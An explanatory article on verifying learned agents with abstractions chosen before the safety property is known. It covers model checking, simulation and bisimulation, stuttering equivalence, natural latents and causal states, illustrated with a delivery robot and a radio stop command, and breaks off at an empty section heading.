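# Building a checkable abstraction of a learned agent before the safety specification is known

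## How a learned agent is checked against a specification

A learned agent is a program that learns through training how to act in an environment. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. This produces a policy, a function that maps the current situation to an action and is usually computed by a neural network. Rewards steer a policy towards good behaviour on average, but they don't guarantee it in rare cases. Testing doesn't either, because it covers only the situations that somebody tried. Formal verification aims to prove that a system has a stated property, for instance that a robot never drives into a person.

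A system's specification is the set of properties it must have. To check an agent against one, a computer would ideally examine the concrete system, which is the agent running in its environment in full detail. That is usually far too much to examine, so engineers work with an abstraction, a smaller model in which each state stands for a set of concrete states. They usually fix the specification first and then decide what the model can leave out, but they can also build the model first and choose the properties later.

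### A robot with 24 states

Suppose a robot delivers parcels inside a building. Its state consists of its position (corridor, junction or dock), whether it carries a load, whether a person is nearby, and whether its camera is recording, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible states. The camera never affects movement, loads or people.

A transition system is the standard way to describe such a system. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking Lecture #2*, defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists which states each action can lead to from each state, some initial states, and a labelling. A label is a basic fact that is true or false in each state. The robot's engineers choose two labels at the start. "Delivered" is true when the robot is at the dock without a load, and "close" is true when it is at the junction with a person nearby. Each label is true in 4 of the 24 states.

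Engineers build properties out of labels, so the choice of labels limits which properties they can state. In Katoen's treatment, only the trace of a run is observable, meaning the sequence of labels that were true at each step, and not the states. If the robot carries a parcel down the corridor, meets someone at the junction, reaches the dock and unloads, its trace is no label, *close*, no label, *delivered*. The trace is the same whether or not the camera was on, because no label describes the camera.

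Adding a label later can take only one line. In PRISM, a widely used modelling language, that line names a condition on the model's variables. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives the example `label "goal" = s=2;`. However, the condition can only mention variables that the model still has.

A transition system lists what can happen, and a Markov decision process (MDP) adds how likely it is. For every state and every available action, the MDP gives a probability distribution over the next states. Say the robot is in the corridor with a load and the action is "drive". The MDP might give a probability of 0.998 that the robot arrives at an empty junction and 0.002 that it finds a person there (the numbers are invented). The MDP does not specify which action the robot takes. Once a policy supplies an action in every state, the result is a Markov chain, in which each state has exactly one distribution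 over next states. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) calls this the chain that the policy induces. This chain is the right thing to verify because whether a policy is safe depends on its environment, and the chain includes both.

### Three sentences in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds a few symbols for time to ordinary logic. We need only two here, □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually" (many authors write G and F). The sign ¬ means "not".

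"The robot is never close to a person" is written as □¬close. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, call this kind of statement a safety property, meaning that nothing bad happens. One finite run that ends in a close state refutes it.

"The robot eventually delivers" becomes ◇delivered. This is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute it, since the delivery might still come. A counterexample must be an infinite run without a delivery, which in a finite model means that the robot gets stuck or loops.

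P≤0.01(◇close) means that the probability of the robot ever being close to a person is at most 0.01. This property applies to the whole Markov chain, since a single run has no probability to bound. Whether it holds depends on how long the robot operates. If each trip has an independent 0.002 chance of a close encounter, the chance over five trips is 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 0.00996, and the property holds. A sixth trip raises the chance to about 0.0119, which violates it. If the robot never stops driving, the probability tends to 1. Engineers therefore often add a time limit, written ◇≤B, which counts only close encounters within B steps.

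### Searching the model

Model checking is an automatic search that decides whether a finite model has a given property. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France developed it independently in the early 1980s. To check □¬close, the program starts from the initial states and follows every transition until it finds no new states. The property holds if the search never reaches a close state. Otherwise, the program returns the path to the close state as a counterexample, which an engineer can replay to see what went wrong.

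Probabilities take some algebra. Write x(s) for the chance of ever reaching a close state from state s. Then x(s) = 1 if s is itself close, and x(s) = 0 if no path from s leads to a close state. In every other state, x(s) is the average of the values at the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

Checking the robot takes at most 24 equations. The solver compares the value at the initial state with 0.01. The calculation doesn't rely on sampled runs, so it weights an event correctly however rare it is.

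Gross's work on bridge maintenance applies this to a trained neural policy that decides each year which of three bridges to repair or replace under a shared budget. The tool, COOL-MC, starts from the initial state, queries the network for an action in each state it reaches, and adds only the states that can follow that action. The model checker then computed, over every state the policy can reach in the model, a 3.5% probability that it would violate safety within 20 years, where 0% was possible. Gross made up the deterioration rates, so the figure doesn't apply to actual bridges.

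Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so twenty facts give over a million. Clarke and colleagues call this growth the state explosion problem. They thought that listing states one by one might still be adequate at about that scale. Clever encodings can handle far more states on some hardware designs, but each new fact still doubles the number, which is the main reason to use an abstraction.

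### Merging states, and a false alarm

An abstraction comes with a map, usually written h, that sends every concrete state to an abstract one. The map merges concrete states that it sends to the same abstract state. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gives the abstraction a step from A to B whenever at least one concrete state in A has a step to at least one concrete state in B. This rule keeps every behaviour of the concrete system, but it can add behaviours that the concrete system does not have.

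Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to prove is □◇red, which means that at every moment the light is red or will be red later. If green and yellow are merged into a single abstract state called "go", the real step from green to yellow becomes a loop from "go" to itself. A model checker then finds the run red, go, go, go and so on forever, and reports a violation. The real light cannot do this, because yellow always changes to red. This kind of false alarm is called a spurious counterexample. Similarly, merging the robot's corridor and junction states into "on the way" would turn the step from one to the other into a loop, and ◇delivered could fail on the abstraction even if the real robot always arrives.

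The generous rule gives a guarantee in the other direction. Clarke and colleagues prove that if the abstraction has the property, so does the concrete system, on two conditions. First, the property must be about all runs, as "never" and "eventually" are, rather than the existence of a particular run. Second, each basic fact the property uses must be either true in all the states merged together or false in all of them. Merging corridor and junction violates the second condition for "close", since a robot with a person nearby is close in one position and not in the other.

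Dropping the camera is much better behaved. The map is

h(position, load, person, camera) = (position, load, person)

and it leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 abstract states, each standing for two concrete ones that differ only in whether the camera is recording. Neither "delivered" nor "close" depends on the camera, so merged states always agree on both labels, and each label now holds in 2 of the 12 states. There are no false alarms either. Since the camera influences nothing else, the robot's chance of moving to any given abstract state is the same with the camera on or off. (A two-way match of this kind is a bisimulation, whereas the traffic light and its abstraction have only the one-way match called a simulation.) For any question in temporal logic about deliveries and close encounters, 12 states are as good as 24.

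In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues describe abstraction as removing or simplifying whatever is "irrelevant to the property under consideration". They point to earlier work on systems whose data values never affect the control flow, where a verifier can leave the data out. The camera is a similar case. But whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the property, so somebody must have a property in mind, or at least a list of labels, before calling any detail irrelevant.

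### Why a neural policy resists direct checking

The delivery robot example has only 24 states because much of the work of simplifying the robot's inputs has already been done. A real robot receives camera pixels or laser distances rather than "person nearby: yes", and a neural network turns these readings into an action. The readings are continuous, so there is no finite list of inputs to check.

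Specialised tools can still prove properties of a network over a whole region of inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the annual competition for such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) give a typical requirement, that the network must never select "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead and sensor noise is bounded. Checking even this kind of requirement is NP-hard, meaning that the time needed by any known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

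An agent makes thousands of decisions, and each one changes what it sees next. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors accumulate over a long run. Checking a whole run requires tracking the network and the environment together, and the set of situations to track grows quickly with the number of steps.

The probabilities in a Markov chain depend on the environment's dynamics, which most verification methods assume are known or closely approximated. In Gross's experiments they are known because the environment is a PRISM model written by hand. The largest model in the weight-programming paper has 16,496 states, and the networks have at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) discuss applying this approach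 to real robots, and call the assumption that a discrete abstraction can model the environment faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". This looks like the most serious of the difficulties, because faster computers and better algorithms help with large networks and long runs but don't correct wrong probabilities in the model.

Where a good model exists, it can be reused to check requirements other than the one it was built for. In the weight-programming experiments, two language models each wrote three small neural policies for a taxi that had to complete two jobs, and all six policies did so with probability 1. Gross then checked the same six against a further requirement, that before both jobs are done, the taxi never carries a passenger while it has fewer than 4 units of fuel. Four satisfied it. The other two satisfied it with probability 0, which the first check had not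 revealed. The second check was easy to run because the model already tracked fuel and passengers.

Suppose an engineer first builds the delivery robot's 12-state model, uses it to settle every question about deliveries and close encounters, and sets aside the 24-state original. If somebody later asks about the camera, the engineer cannot answer from the 12-state model, because it does not track the camera.

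## What it means to build an abstraction without a property in mind

Dropping the camera left the delivery robot with 12 states, which are enough to answer any temporal logic question about deliveries and close encounters. The engineer had to choose those two labels before dropping the camera, but didn't need to know which question would be asked.

### The order of two choices

A verifier has to choose a property to check and an abstraction to check it on. In specification-first verification, the verifier chooses the property first and tailors the abstraction to it. In the property-agnostic order, the verifier builds the abstraction before knowing the property, so the abstraction has to work for every property in some class.

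Write M for the concrete system, A for an abstraction, Φ for the class of properties, and A ⊨ φ for "A has the property φ". The two orders make different demands:

- Specification-first: for every φ in Φ there is an A such that A ⊨ φ exactly when M ⊨ φ.
- Property-agnostic: there is an A such that, for every φ in Φ, A ⊨ φ exactly when M ⊨ φ.

In the first line, A can depend on φ, but in the second, the same A must work for every φ. (If an abstraction preserves verdicts in only one direction, as the merged traffic light does, "exactly when" weakens to "only if".) The system M itself always meets both conditions, so A is useful only if it is much smaller than M.

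Suppose the delivery robot drives the same way whether or not it carries a load and whether or not anyone is nearby. To check that it is never close to a person, the engineer needs to model only its position and whether anyone is nearby, which takes 3 × 2 = 6 states. To check that it eventually delivers, the engineer needs only its position and load, which also takes 6 states. Each model is half the size of the 12-state one. But if somebody later asks whether the robot is ever close to a person before its first delivery, the engineer has to build another model, because neither small one has both labels. The 12-state model already covers this question.

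### The class of questions

No abstraction smaller than the system can answer every question about it. If each concrete state has its own label ("the system is in exactly this state now"), no two states agree on all labels, so the engineer cannot merge any of them. An "agnostic" abstraction is therefore agnostic only within a stated class of properties, and that class depends on the labels, the logic and the time horizon.

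Labels are the easiest of these to overlook. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) train a small Markov decision process to stand in for a learned agent and its environment. They say a user can "check any desired agent property" on this model, rather than only those on a predefined list. But their guarantees assume that every concrete state has the same labels as the abstract state it maps to, so the property must be built from the labels they started with. If "recording" is not one of those labels, training can merge states that differ only in whether the camera is recording.

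Abstract states can sometimes be labeled after they are chosen. In *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021), the agent learns on abstract states from the start, and the verification step then builds a transition system from those states and determines which basic facts hold in each. A new fact can be added this way only if merged states agree on it, so this method cannot recover the camera information lost in merging.

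The time horizon matters because differences between states can take many steps to appear. Suppose a battery holds 0 to 100 units and loses one per step, which gives 101 states. An engineer who only asks about the first 10 steps can replace every starting level above 11 with 11 and count down from there. This model needs only 12 states and correctly predicts whether the battery is flat at every step up to the tenth. But at the eleventh step, the model's battery is flat even if the real one started full. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez's guarantees concern discounted properties, in which an event counts for less the later it happens, so their horizon is gradual rather than a fixed cutoff.

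The choice of logic can matter even when the labels and horizon stay the same. *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi, 2013) compares a system that counts up from 1 forever with one that alternates between 1 and 0. Every state of either system contains exactly one number. A formula that cannot track a number from one state to another has the same truth value in both systems, so for such formulas the two-state system is a perfect abstraction of the infinite counter. The formula "once a number has gone, it never comes back" does track a number across states, and it is true of the counter but false of the two-state system.

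### One abstraction for all formulas with k variables

The same work contains an unusually clear example of building an abstraction before the property is known. Belardinelli and colleagues study business processes in which software agents read and write databases, such as a customer, a manufacturer and a supplier who exchange purchase orders. An order number can be any string of characters, so the system has infinitely many states. Their logic can quantify over data ("for every order x") and express time and what each agent knows.

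Their programs have a property called uniformity. A program may test whether two order numbers are equal, but it may not behave differently because a number happens to be 417, unless the program text mentions 417. Only the pattern of equal and unequal values matters, so a finite stock of values can replace the infinite one. Corollary 6.8 states how many are enough:

|U| ≥ 2b + |C| + max(N, k)

Here U is the finite stock of values, b is the largest number of distinct values in any one state, C is the set of constants in the program, N is the largest number of parameters that the agents' actions can have in a single joint step, and k is the number of distinct variables in the formula. The term 2b appears because the proof involves both a state and its successor, and each can contain up to b values.

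Suppose b = 10, there are five constants, and N = 4. Then 20 + 5 + 4 = 29 values are enough for every formula with up to four variables. A formula with six variables needs 31, so the verifier has to build a larger model. The number of variables is the only feature of the formula that affects the required size, so the verifier can reuse one model for all formulas with up to a given number of variables. For k = N, Belardinelli and colleagues call the procedure "specification-independent".

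The result requires a bound b, which a designer can enforce by writing it into the rules for each action. Checking the finite model is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the description. Uniformity is the larger obstacle for learned agents. A neural network that reads order numbers may well treat 417 differently from 418, and nothing in its training prevents this. The corollary proves that one finite abstraction can serve every formula with at most k variables without loss, but only for uniform programs, and neural networks are usually not uniform.

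### Specification mining, interpretability and world models

Specification mining is one of several other lines of work that also begin without a given property. It infers candidate properties to check from recorded behaviour, but doesn't necessarily produce a model to check them on.

Interpretability researchers look inside a network for parts that correspond to concepts people recognise. They might find a neuron that is active whenever a person is near the robot. That could help an engineer choose labels, but by itself it proves nothing about what the robot will do over a thousand steps. An abstraction in the sense used here needs preservation, the guarantee that a verdict reached on the abstract model also holds for the system.

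A predictive world model is a learned model that forecasts what an agent will observe next. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, distinguishes such models from verifiable ones, which a model checker can also analyse and which carry a measure of their own error. The paper proposes a research agenda rather than a finished system, and it covers learning a model both before and after the specification is known. In the main loop, the agent learns its world model and policy together under a specification that somebody supplies. The longer-term aim is a persistent model that people can query about objectives nobody had in mind during training.

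### Abstractions defined by the questions they answer

Outside verification, alignment researcher John Wentworth's *What is Abstraction?* (2019) defines an abstraction in terms of a detailed model and a set of queries about it. The minimal abstract model keeps exactly the information relevant to the queries. A street map, for example, omits potholes and power lines but still gives reliable answers about distances and routes. In its most literal form, the minimal model is a table of the queries' probabilities. For a single yes-or-no query, the table has one entry, the answer. The smallest abstraction for one property is therefore its verdict, so it cannot be built until the verdict is known.

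Wentworth also noticed that, under this definition, anything is an abstraction of anything if people may choose the queries after seeing the map, because they can pick whatever the map happens to contain. Similarly, if engineers could choose the properties after seeing the model, every model would be property-agnostic for the properties it happens to preserve. To avoid this, an engineer has to state the class of questions independently of the model.

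A later version of *What is Abstraction?* gets the class from distance. For a part X of the world, the abstraction keeps a summary f(X) such that

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

for every Y that is far enough from X. When someone types 4+3 into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor make no difference a few microns away, but the numbers do. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points with a mass. Nobody has to list the queries one by one, because the class contains everything about distant variables.

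Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace distance with a condition on shared information. Two people, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latents, which are variables that they do not observe directly. They agree on how to split the observations into parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
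- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature is a natural latent for two separate chunks of a gas at thermal equilibrium. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about the molecules in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" direction holds because Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, each of which trivially mediates between the parts. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

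Suppose Alice builds an abstraction today and Bob identifies a new hazard next year. The theorem ensures that Bob can express Alice's variables in his terms. But building the abstraction before the hazard is known requires the opposite, that her variables can express his hazard. A companion result covers part of this, because it shows that a natural latent determines every quantity that each part of the system determines on its own. The result doesn't cover the position of a single molecule, since only one part reveals it. It also doesn't cover whether the robot's camera was recording, if the camera's own log is the only place that shows this.

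Exact natural latents often do not exist, and the choice of parts affects the result. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review from 2023, gives the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a point. Their positions share information, because knowing either one is enough to tell which side the other is on. Describing the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles removes the shared information.

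Small disagreements in people's predictions can also produce large differences in their natural latents. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one person is almost certain that a million-bit message is a copy of another, and a second person is almost certain that the two messages are unrelated. About 50 bits of evidence would move either person to the other's view, yet their natural latents differ by a million bits. Fifty bits is strong evidence, equivalent to odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1, so the example is less alarming than it sounds. It still rules out the general guarantee that was the post's goal, that people with nearly the same predictions have nearly the same natural latents.

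In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly progress report, Wentworth concedes that natural latents may indicate which variables belong in a high-level description but reveal little about the laws that connect them. This is a more basic gap for verification, because a model checker needs those laws to follow transitions.

### Causal states

Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, builds the transitions in. It splits a stream of observations into past and future and puts two pasts in the same class when they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

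past ~ past′ exactly when P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

Causal states are the coarsest grouping of pasts that loses no information about future observations, so they can be used to answer any question about those observations. The current causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state, so a model checker can follow the transitions between states.

A warning light never flashes in two consecutive seconds, and after a dark second it flashes with probability 1/2. It has infinitely many possible pasts but only two causal states, "just flashed" and "just dark". No exact natural latent exists between its past and its future. The causal state can always be determined from the past, but not always from the future, because a dark second can follow either state. Only a constant can always be determined from either one alone, and a constant does not make the past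 and future independent.

A natural latent must be recoverable from every part, whereas a causal state need only be recoverable from the past. The weaker condition suits verification, which proceeds forward from a known starting point. However, even some simple random processes have infinitely many causal states. Causal states also depend on the choice of observations, as any abstraction does. For example, they leave out the camera if the only observations are the labels "delivered" and "close", but include it if the camera's indicator light is also observed.

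### The argument for building first

The case for building the abstraction before choosing the property rests on four premises:

1. People recognise some hazards only after an agent is in use.
2. Checking each new property on the original agent costs too much.
3. One model of manageable size can preserve enough to answer the new questions.
4. The model's vocabulary can express the new hazard.

Some hazards come to light late, often because the world has changed. Delgrange imagines a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and later finds a rarely used shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there, and they never appeared in the training data. An abstraction built before anyone knew about the forklifts would give the wrong result for collisions, however carefully someone specified the safety property.

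The claim that a general abstraction saves time has some support, because checking even one requirement on a neural network is NP-hard. But the alternative is usually a fresh abstraction for each new property, which may be small and quick to build. Suppose the general abstraction takes K hours to build, and each question then takes a hours, compared with s hours using a fresh abstraction. Building the general abstraction first saves time only after more than K/(s − a) questions. With K = 100, a = 1 and s = 11, the saving starts at the eleventh question. Retraining the agent can restart the count, since the general abstraction describes the old agent.

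The most doubtful of the four is whether one model can preserve enough. Suppose a system has 20 on/off features that do not influence one another. A question about one of them, such as whether a particular valve ever opens, needs a model with 2 states. A flat model, which lists every combination of all 20 features as a separate state, needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. An engineer who builds a flat model before knowing which feature will matter has to include all of these states.

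An obvious alternative is to keep 20 separate two-state models, 40 states in all, and treat the system as their product. This works well for many questions. For instance, the probability that all 20 features are on at step 100 is the product of 20 probabilities. The probability that all 20 are on together at least once in the first 100 steps is harder to find, because the chances at different steps are not independent, and the model checker may have to build the combined states after all.

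The saving also shrinks when the features interact. If they interact in groups of five, the engineer needs four models of 2⁵ = 32 states, or 128 in all. A neural policy that takes all 20 features as input can make each feature depend on all the others, and then the engineer can no longer split the system into parts.

Merging states keeps the model small, but according to *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), it may remove essential information and leave the check inconclusive. Which information is essential depends on the question. A commenter on Wentworth's 2019 post gave the example of music files, which leave out what humans cannot hear and would work badly for a listener with different hearing. Wentworth replied that some information is useful for a far wider range of goals than other information. For example, DNA written as a string of four letters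 serves many more purposes than a cryptographic hash of it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the widely useful part is small. According to the 2023 review, none of the theorems about natural abstractions show this either.

Even a model that preserves a lot of information may lack the variables needed to describe a new hazard. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter observes that people often care about things that typical sensors do not determine. Whether a person felt threatened by the robot is a plausible example. A model can also contain the relevant information in a form that nobody can use, as an encrypted file does. Engineers can guard against missing variables by keeping more of them, but that makes the model larger. For instance, keeping the delivery robot's camera in the model in case somebody asks about privacy takes it from 12 states back to 24.

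## Properties that survive an exact abstraction

When the engineer checks the 12-state model instead of the 24-state robot, a result applies to the robot only if the abstraction preserves the property checked. Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, distinguishes weak from strong preservation. Weak preservation means that any property true of the model is true of the system, and strong preservation means that any property false of the model is also false of the system. Which form an abstraction provides depends on how closely its steps match the system's.

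### Matching steps one way and both ways

A simulation is a relation between concrete states and abstract states that meets three conditions:

1. Every initial state of the system is related to an initial state of the model.
2. Related states have the same labels.
3. If s is related to a, and the system has a step from s to s′, then the model has a step from a to some a′ that is related to s′.

Suppose the delivery robot makes a single trip through an empty building. It carries a parcel from the corridor to the junction, then to the dock, where it unloads and stays. The only label is "delivered". Merging the corridor and junction into one state, "on the way", creates a loop at that state, as before. The model can match everything the robot does, so it simulates the robot. The three conditions allow the model's extra steps around the loop.

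A bisimulation forbids behavior in the model that the system cannot match. *Bisimulation Minimization* (Katoen, 2006) adds conditions 1 and 3 in the other direction: every initial state of the model is related to an initial state of the system, and whenever a has a step to a′, each s related to a has a step to some s′ related to a′. "On the way" fails the second of these because the model can step from there straight to the dock, but a robot in the corridor can step only to the junction.

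Dropping the camera from the full robot passes the test. Merged states agree on "delivered" and "close", so condition 2 holds. Deleting the camera from both ends of any concrete step gives a step of the model, so condition 3 holds. The reverse of condition 3 also holds. Each step of the 12-state model comes from at least one concrete step, and the robot can make the same move whether the camera is on or off, because the camera has no influence on position, load or people. Both the camera-on and camera-off versions of a merged state can therefore match the model's step.

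This is a bisimulation only for the two chosen labels. In *Modular Minimization of Finite State Machines*, Bustan and Grumberg define bisimulation relative to a chosen set of outputs and prove that it still holds for any subset of them, so an engineer who later cares only about deliveries can keep using the 12-state model. The result does not extend to larger sets. If "recording" is added as a label, the two concrete states that each abstract state represents differ on it, and condition 2 fails.

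### Finding the coarsest bisimulation by hand

The partition refinement algorithm finds which states to merge. It starts by grouping states with the same labels into blocks. It then splits any block whose members differ in which blocks they can step into, and repeats this until no more blocks split.

The single trip through the empty building has four stages: C (corridor, loaded), J (junction, loaded), D (dock, loaded) and U (dock, unloaded). The camera either stays on or stays off throughout, which makes eight states. Each letter below stands for two of them, one for each camera setting.

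| Pass | Blocks | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {C, J, D}, {U} | Only U has the label "delivered" |
| 1 | {C, J}, {D}, {U} | Only D can step into {U} from the unlabelled block |
| 2 | {C}, {J}, {D}, {U} | J can step into {D}, and C cannot |
| 3 | No change | |

Four blocks remain, each containing one camera-on and one camera-off state. The algorithm produced this grouping without any input marking the camera as irrelevant. If "recording" were a second label, the starting partition would have four blocks instead of two, and the algorithm would end with each of the eight states in its own block.

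Turning each block into a single state gives the quotient. Bustan and Grumberg prove that the quotient is the smallest machine, in both states and transitions, that is bisimulation equivalent to the original for the chosen outputs. It can be much smaller than the original. In Katoen's example, the bakery algorithm, two programs take numbered tickets to decide which may use a shared resource. Each new ticket is one higher than the other program's, so the numbers can grow without limit and the system has infinitely many states. Only the order of the tickets affects what happens next, and the quotient has nine states, none of which has both programs using the resource.

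### What a one-way match preserves

The preservation results refer to two logics. A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. □¬close and ◇delivered are both LTL formulas. CTL\* adds two symbols, ∀ for "on every run from here" and ∃ for "on some run from here", and allows formulas to nest them. The universal part of CTL\* excludes ∃ and permits "not" only directly in front of a label, since ¬∀ could otherwise be used to express ∃.

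*Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) proves that every universal CTL\* formula true of such a model is also true of the system. The proof replaces each state s in a run of the system with its abstract state h(s). The result is a run of the model, because the model can match every step. If all runs of the model satisfy a formula, this one does too. The labels of the two runs agree at every position, so the original run also satisfies the formula. For nested formulas, the proof repeats this argument from the innermost part outwards.

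The argument doesn't work in reverse, because the model may have runs that the system doesn't, such as the one in which the traffic light stays on "go" forever.

One of their test cases was a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, which was impractical to check directly. They replaced one input and the result with their remainders after division by m, and ran the check for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. Each abstract model could check only the result's remainder for one value of m. But no two of these values share a factor, so the five remainders together determine any whole number below 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 32 = 110,880, which covers every 16-bit result. The whole check took just under half an hour on a workstation of the time.

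However, the specification accepted an overflow signal in place of a correct product, so a circuit that always signalled overflow would have passed. Remainders contain no information about size, so Clarke, Grumberg and Long ruled this out with another model, which kept only the approximate logarithm of each number. Checking multiplication therefore took six models of one small circuit. Dehnert, Katoen and Parker note in *SMT-Based Bisimulation Minimisation of Markov Models* that abstractions that add behaviour usually have to be built separately for each property. This is a serious drawback for an engineer who does not have the property yet, even though every "yes" from such a model is reliable within its class.

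### A robot that can be stopped only in the model

"The robot can always be stopped" is outside that class. In CTL\* it is

∀□∃◇stopped

which means that from every state the robot can get into, some continuation leads to a stop. The inner ∃ makes this a claim about a possibility.

Let the stop command travel by radio. While the robot is moving with a working radio, it can keep moving, stop, or lose the connection. Once it has lost the connection, it keeps moving and never reconnects. A stopped robot stays stopped. The engineer has one label, "stopped", and merges the two moving states:

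| | Steps available |
|---|---|
| System: moving, radio working | keep moving, stop, lose radio |
| System: moving, radio lost | keep moving |
| Model: moving | keep moving, stop |

The model simulates the system, and their labels match. In the model, a moving robot always has a step to "stopped", so ∀□∃◇stopped is true. In the system, the formula is false because the robot can no longer reach "stopped" once the radio fails. Checking the model would therefore report an unsafe system as safe, which is worse than a false alarm.

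Clarke and colleagues warn that abstraction adds behaviour, so a claim that some run exists may be true of the abstraction only because of an added run. Their example is the absence of deadlock, which they say requires proving a stronger property about progress. In a footnote, they add that one of the three thinks people should want the stronger property anyway, preferring "systems that will do something useful to those that might".

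Following that advice, the engineer could add a label for the stop command and require that every run reach a stop after every such command. This universal formula fails on the merged model because a moving robot can ignore the command forever. The engineer would then trace the counterexample to the radio.

Another remedy is to record two kinds of step. A possible step from A to B exists when at least one concrete state in A can step into B, and a definite step exists when all of them can. The model checker uses possible steps for ∀ and definite steps for ∃. Every chain of definite steps corresponds to a real run from each concrete state in its first abstract state. In the example, the step from "moving" to "stopped" is possible but not definite, so the check no longer confirms that the robot can be stopped. It doesn't refute this either, so the engineer learns only that the model is too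 coarse for this question.

### What a two-way match preserves

A bisimulation removes this difficulty. Katoen's proof takes two related states and a run from one of them, and builds a run from the other step by step, with matching labels throughout. Since this works in both directions, ∃, ∀ and "not" all carry over, so every CTL\* formula has the same truth value in the model and the system. In the radio example, partition refinement would have separated the two moving states on the first pass, because only one of them can step into the "stopped" block.

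Clarke, Grumberg and Long report that, in their experience, requiring an abstraction to be exact generally allows very little simplification. This is weaker evidence against bisimulation than it may seem, because their condition is stricter. If the model has a step from A to B, they require every concrete state in A to have a step to every concrete state in B. An abstraction that drops a camera's fixed setting violates this condition, because no camera-on state can step to a camera-off state. The same abstraction satisfies bisimulation, which requires only that every concrete state in A have a step to some concrete state in B.

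Conversely, if every state has only finitely many next states, then two states that satisfy exactly the same formulas are bisimilar. This is the Hennessy–Milner theorem. It holds even for a small logic with only labels, "not", "and", and ∃◯φ, which means that some next state satisfies φ.

The proof is short. Assume that s and t satisfy the same formulas, but s has a step to a state s′ for which t has no equivalent next state. Let t₁, …, tₙ be the next states of t. Each tᵢ differs from s′ on some formula, so there is a φᵢ that is true in s′ and false in tᵢ. Then

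∃◯(φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ)

is true in s and false in t, which contradicts the assumption. Equivalence of formulas therefore meets the step-matching condition and is itself a bisimulation. In the delivery example, ∃◯∃◯delivered is true at the junction and false in the corridor, which is why the second pass separated them.

The finiteness condition is necessary because the conjunction could otherwise be infinitely long. For example, two robots might each fix their number of trips in their first step. The first can pick any whole number, and the second can do the same or choose to drive forever. The robots are not bisimilar, because no option of the first matches driving forever. But a formula with n nested ◯ signs covers only the next n steps, during which driving forever is the same as a long enough finite drive, so no formula of the small logic can distinguish the two robots.

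For finite systems, the theorem implies that the bisimulation quotient is the smallest model that gives exact answers to every CTL\* question about the chosen labels. If an engineer merges two states that are not bisimilar, some formula is true in one and false in the other, so the merged state gives the wrong answer for one of them. Katoen points out that any part of CTL\* containing "not", "and" and ◯ distinguishes the same states, so an engineer who promises exact answers only for those simple formulas still needs the same model. To get a smaller one, the engineer has to give up a label, the claims about possibilities, or ◯.

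### Giving up the next step

The partition of the single trip separated corridor, junction and dock only because each was a different number of steps from delivery. Many safety questions don't depend on that number. Stuttering equivalence ignores it by treating a run of identical labels, however long, as a single label. One step in one system may match several steps in the other, as long as the intermediate states all stay in the starting state's class.

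The corridor, junction and loaded dock now fall into one class, "not yet delivered", so the trip has two abstract states. The model has no loop at "not yet delivered", because no concrete run can stay in that class forever. Similarly, with "red" as the traffic light's only label, green and yellow still merge into "go", but the loop at "go" disappears and □◇red is true, as it should be. The states are the same as in the abstraction that produced the false alarm, and only the rule for steps has changed.

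If the equivalence treats endless stays separately in this way, every CTL\* formula without ◯ has the same truth value in both systems. The proof again matches runs, but stretch by stretch instead of step by step.

Stuttering equivalence does not preserve ◯ ("next"), so it does not preserve deadlines either, because "within two steps" means now, next, or the step after that. From the corridor, the robot needs three steps to deliver but the two-state model needs one, so "delivers within two steps" is true of the model and false of the robot. If an engineer expects questions such as "does the robot stop within half a second of the command?", stuttering equivalence is unsuitable unless the model's labels include a clock.

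### Matching probabilities

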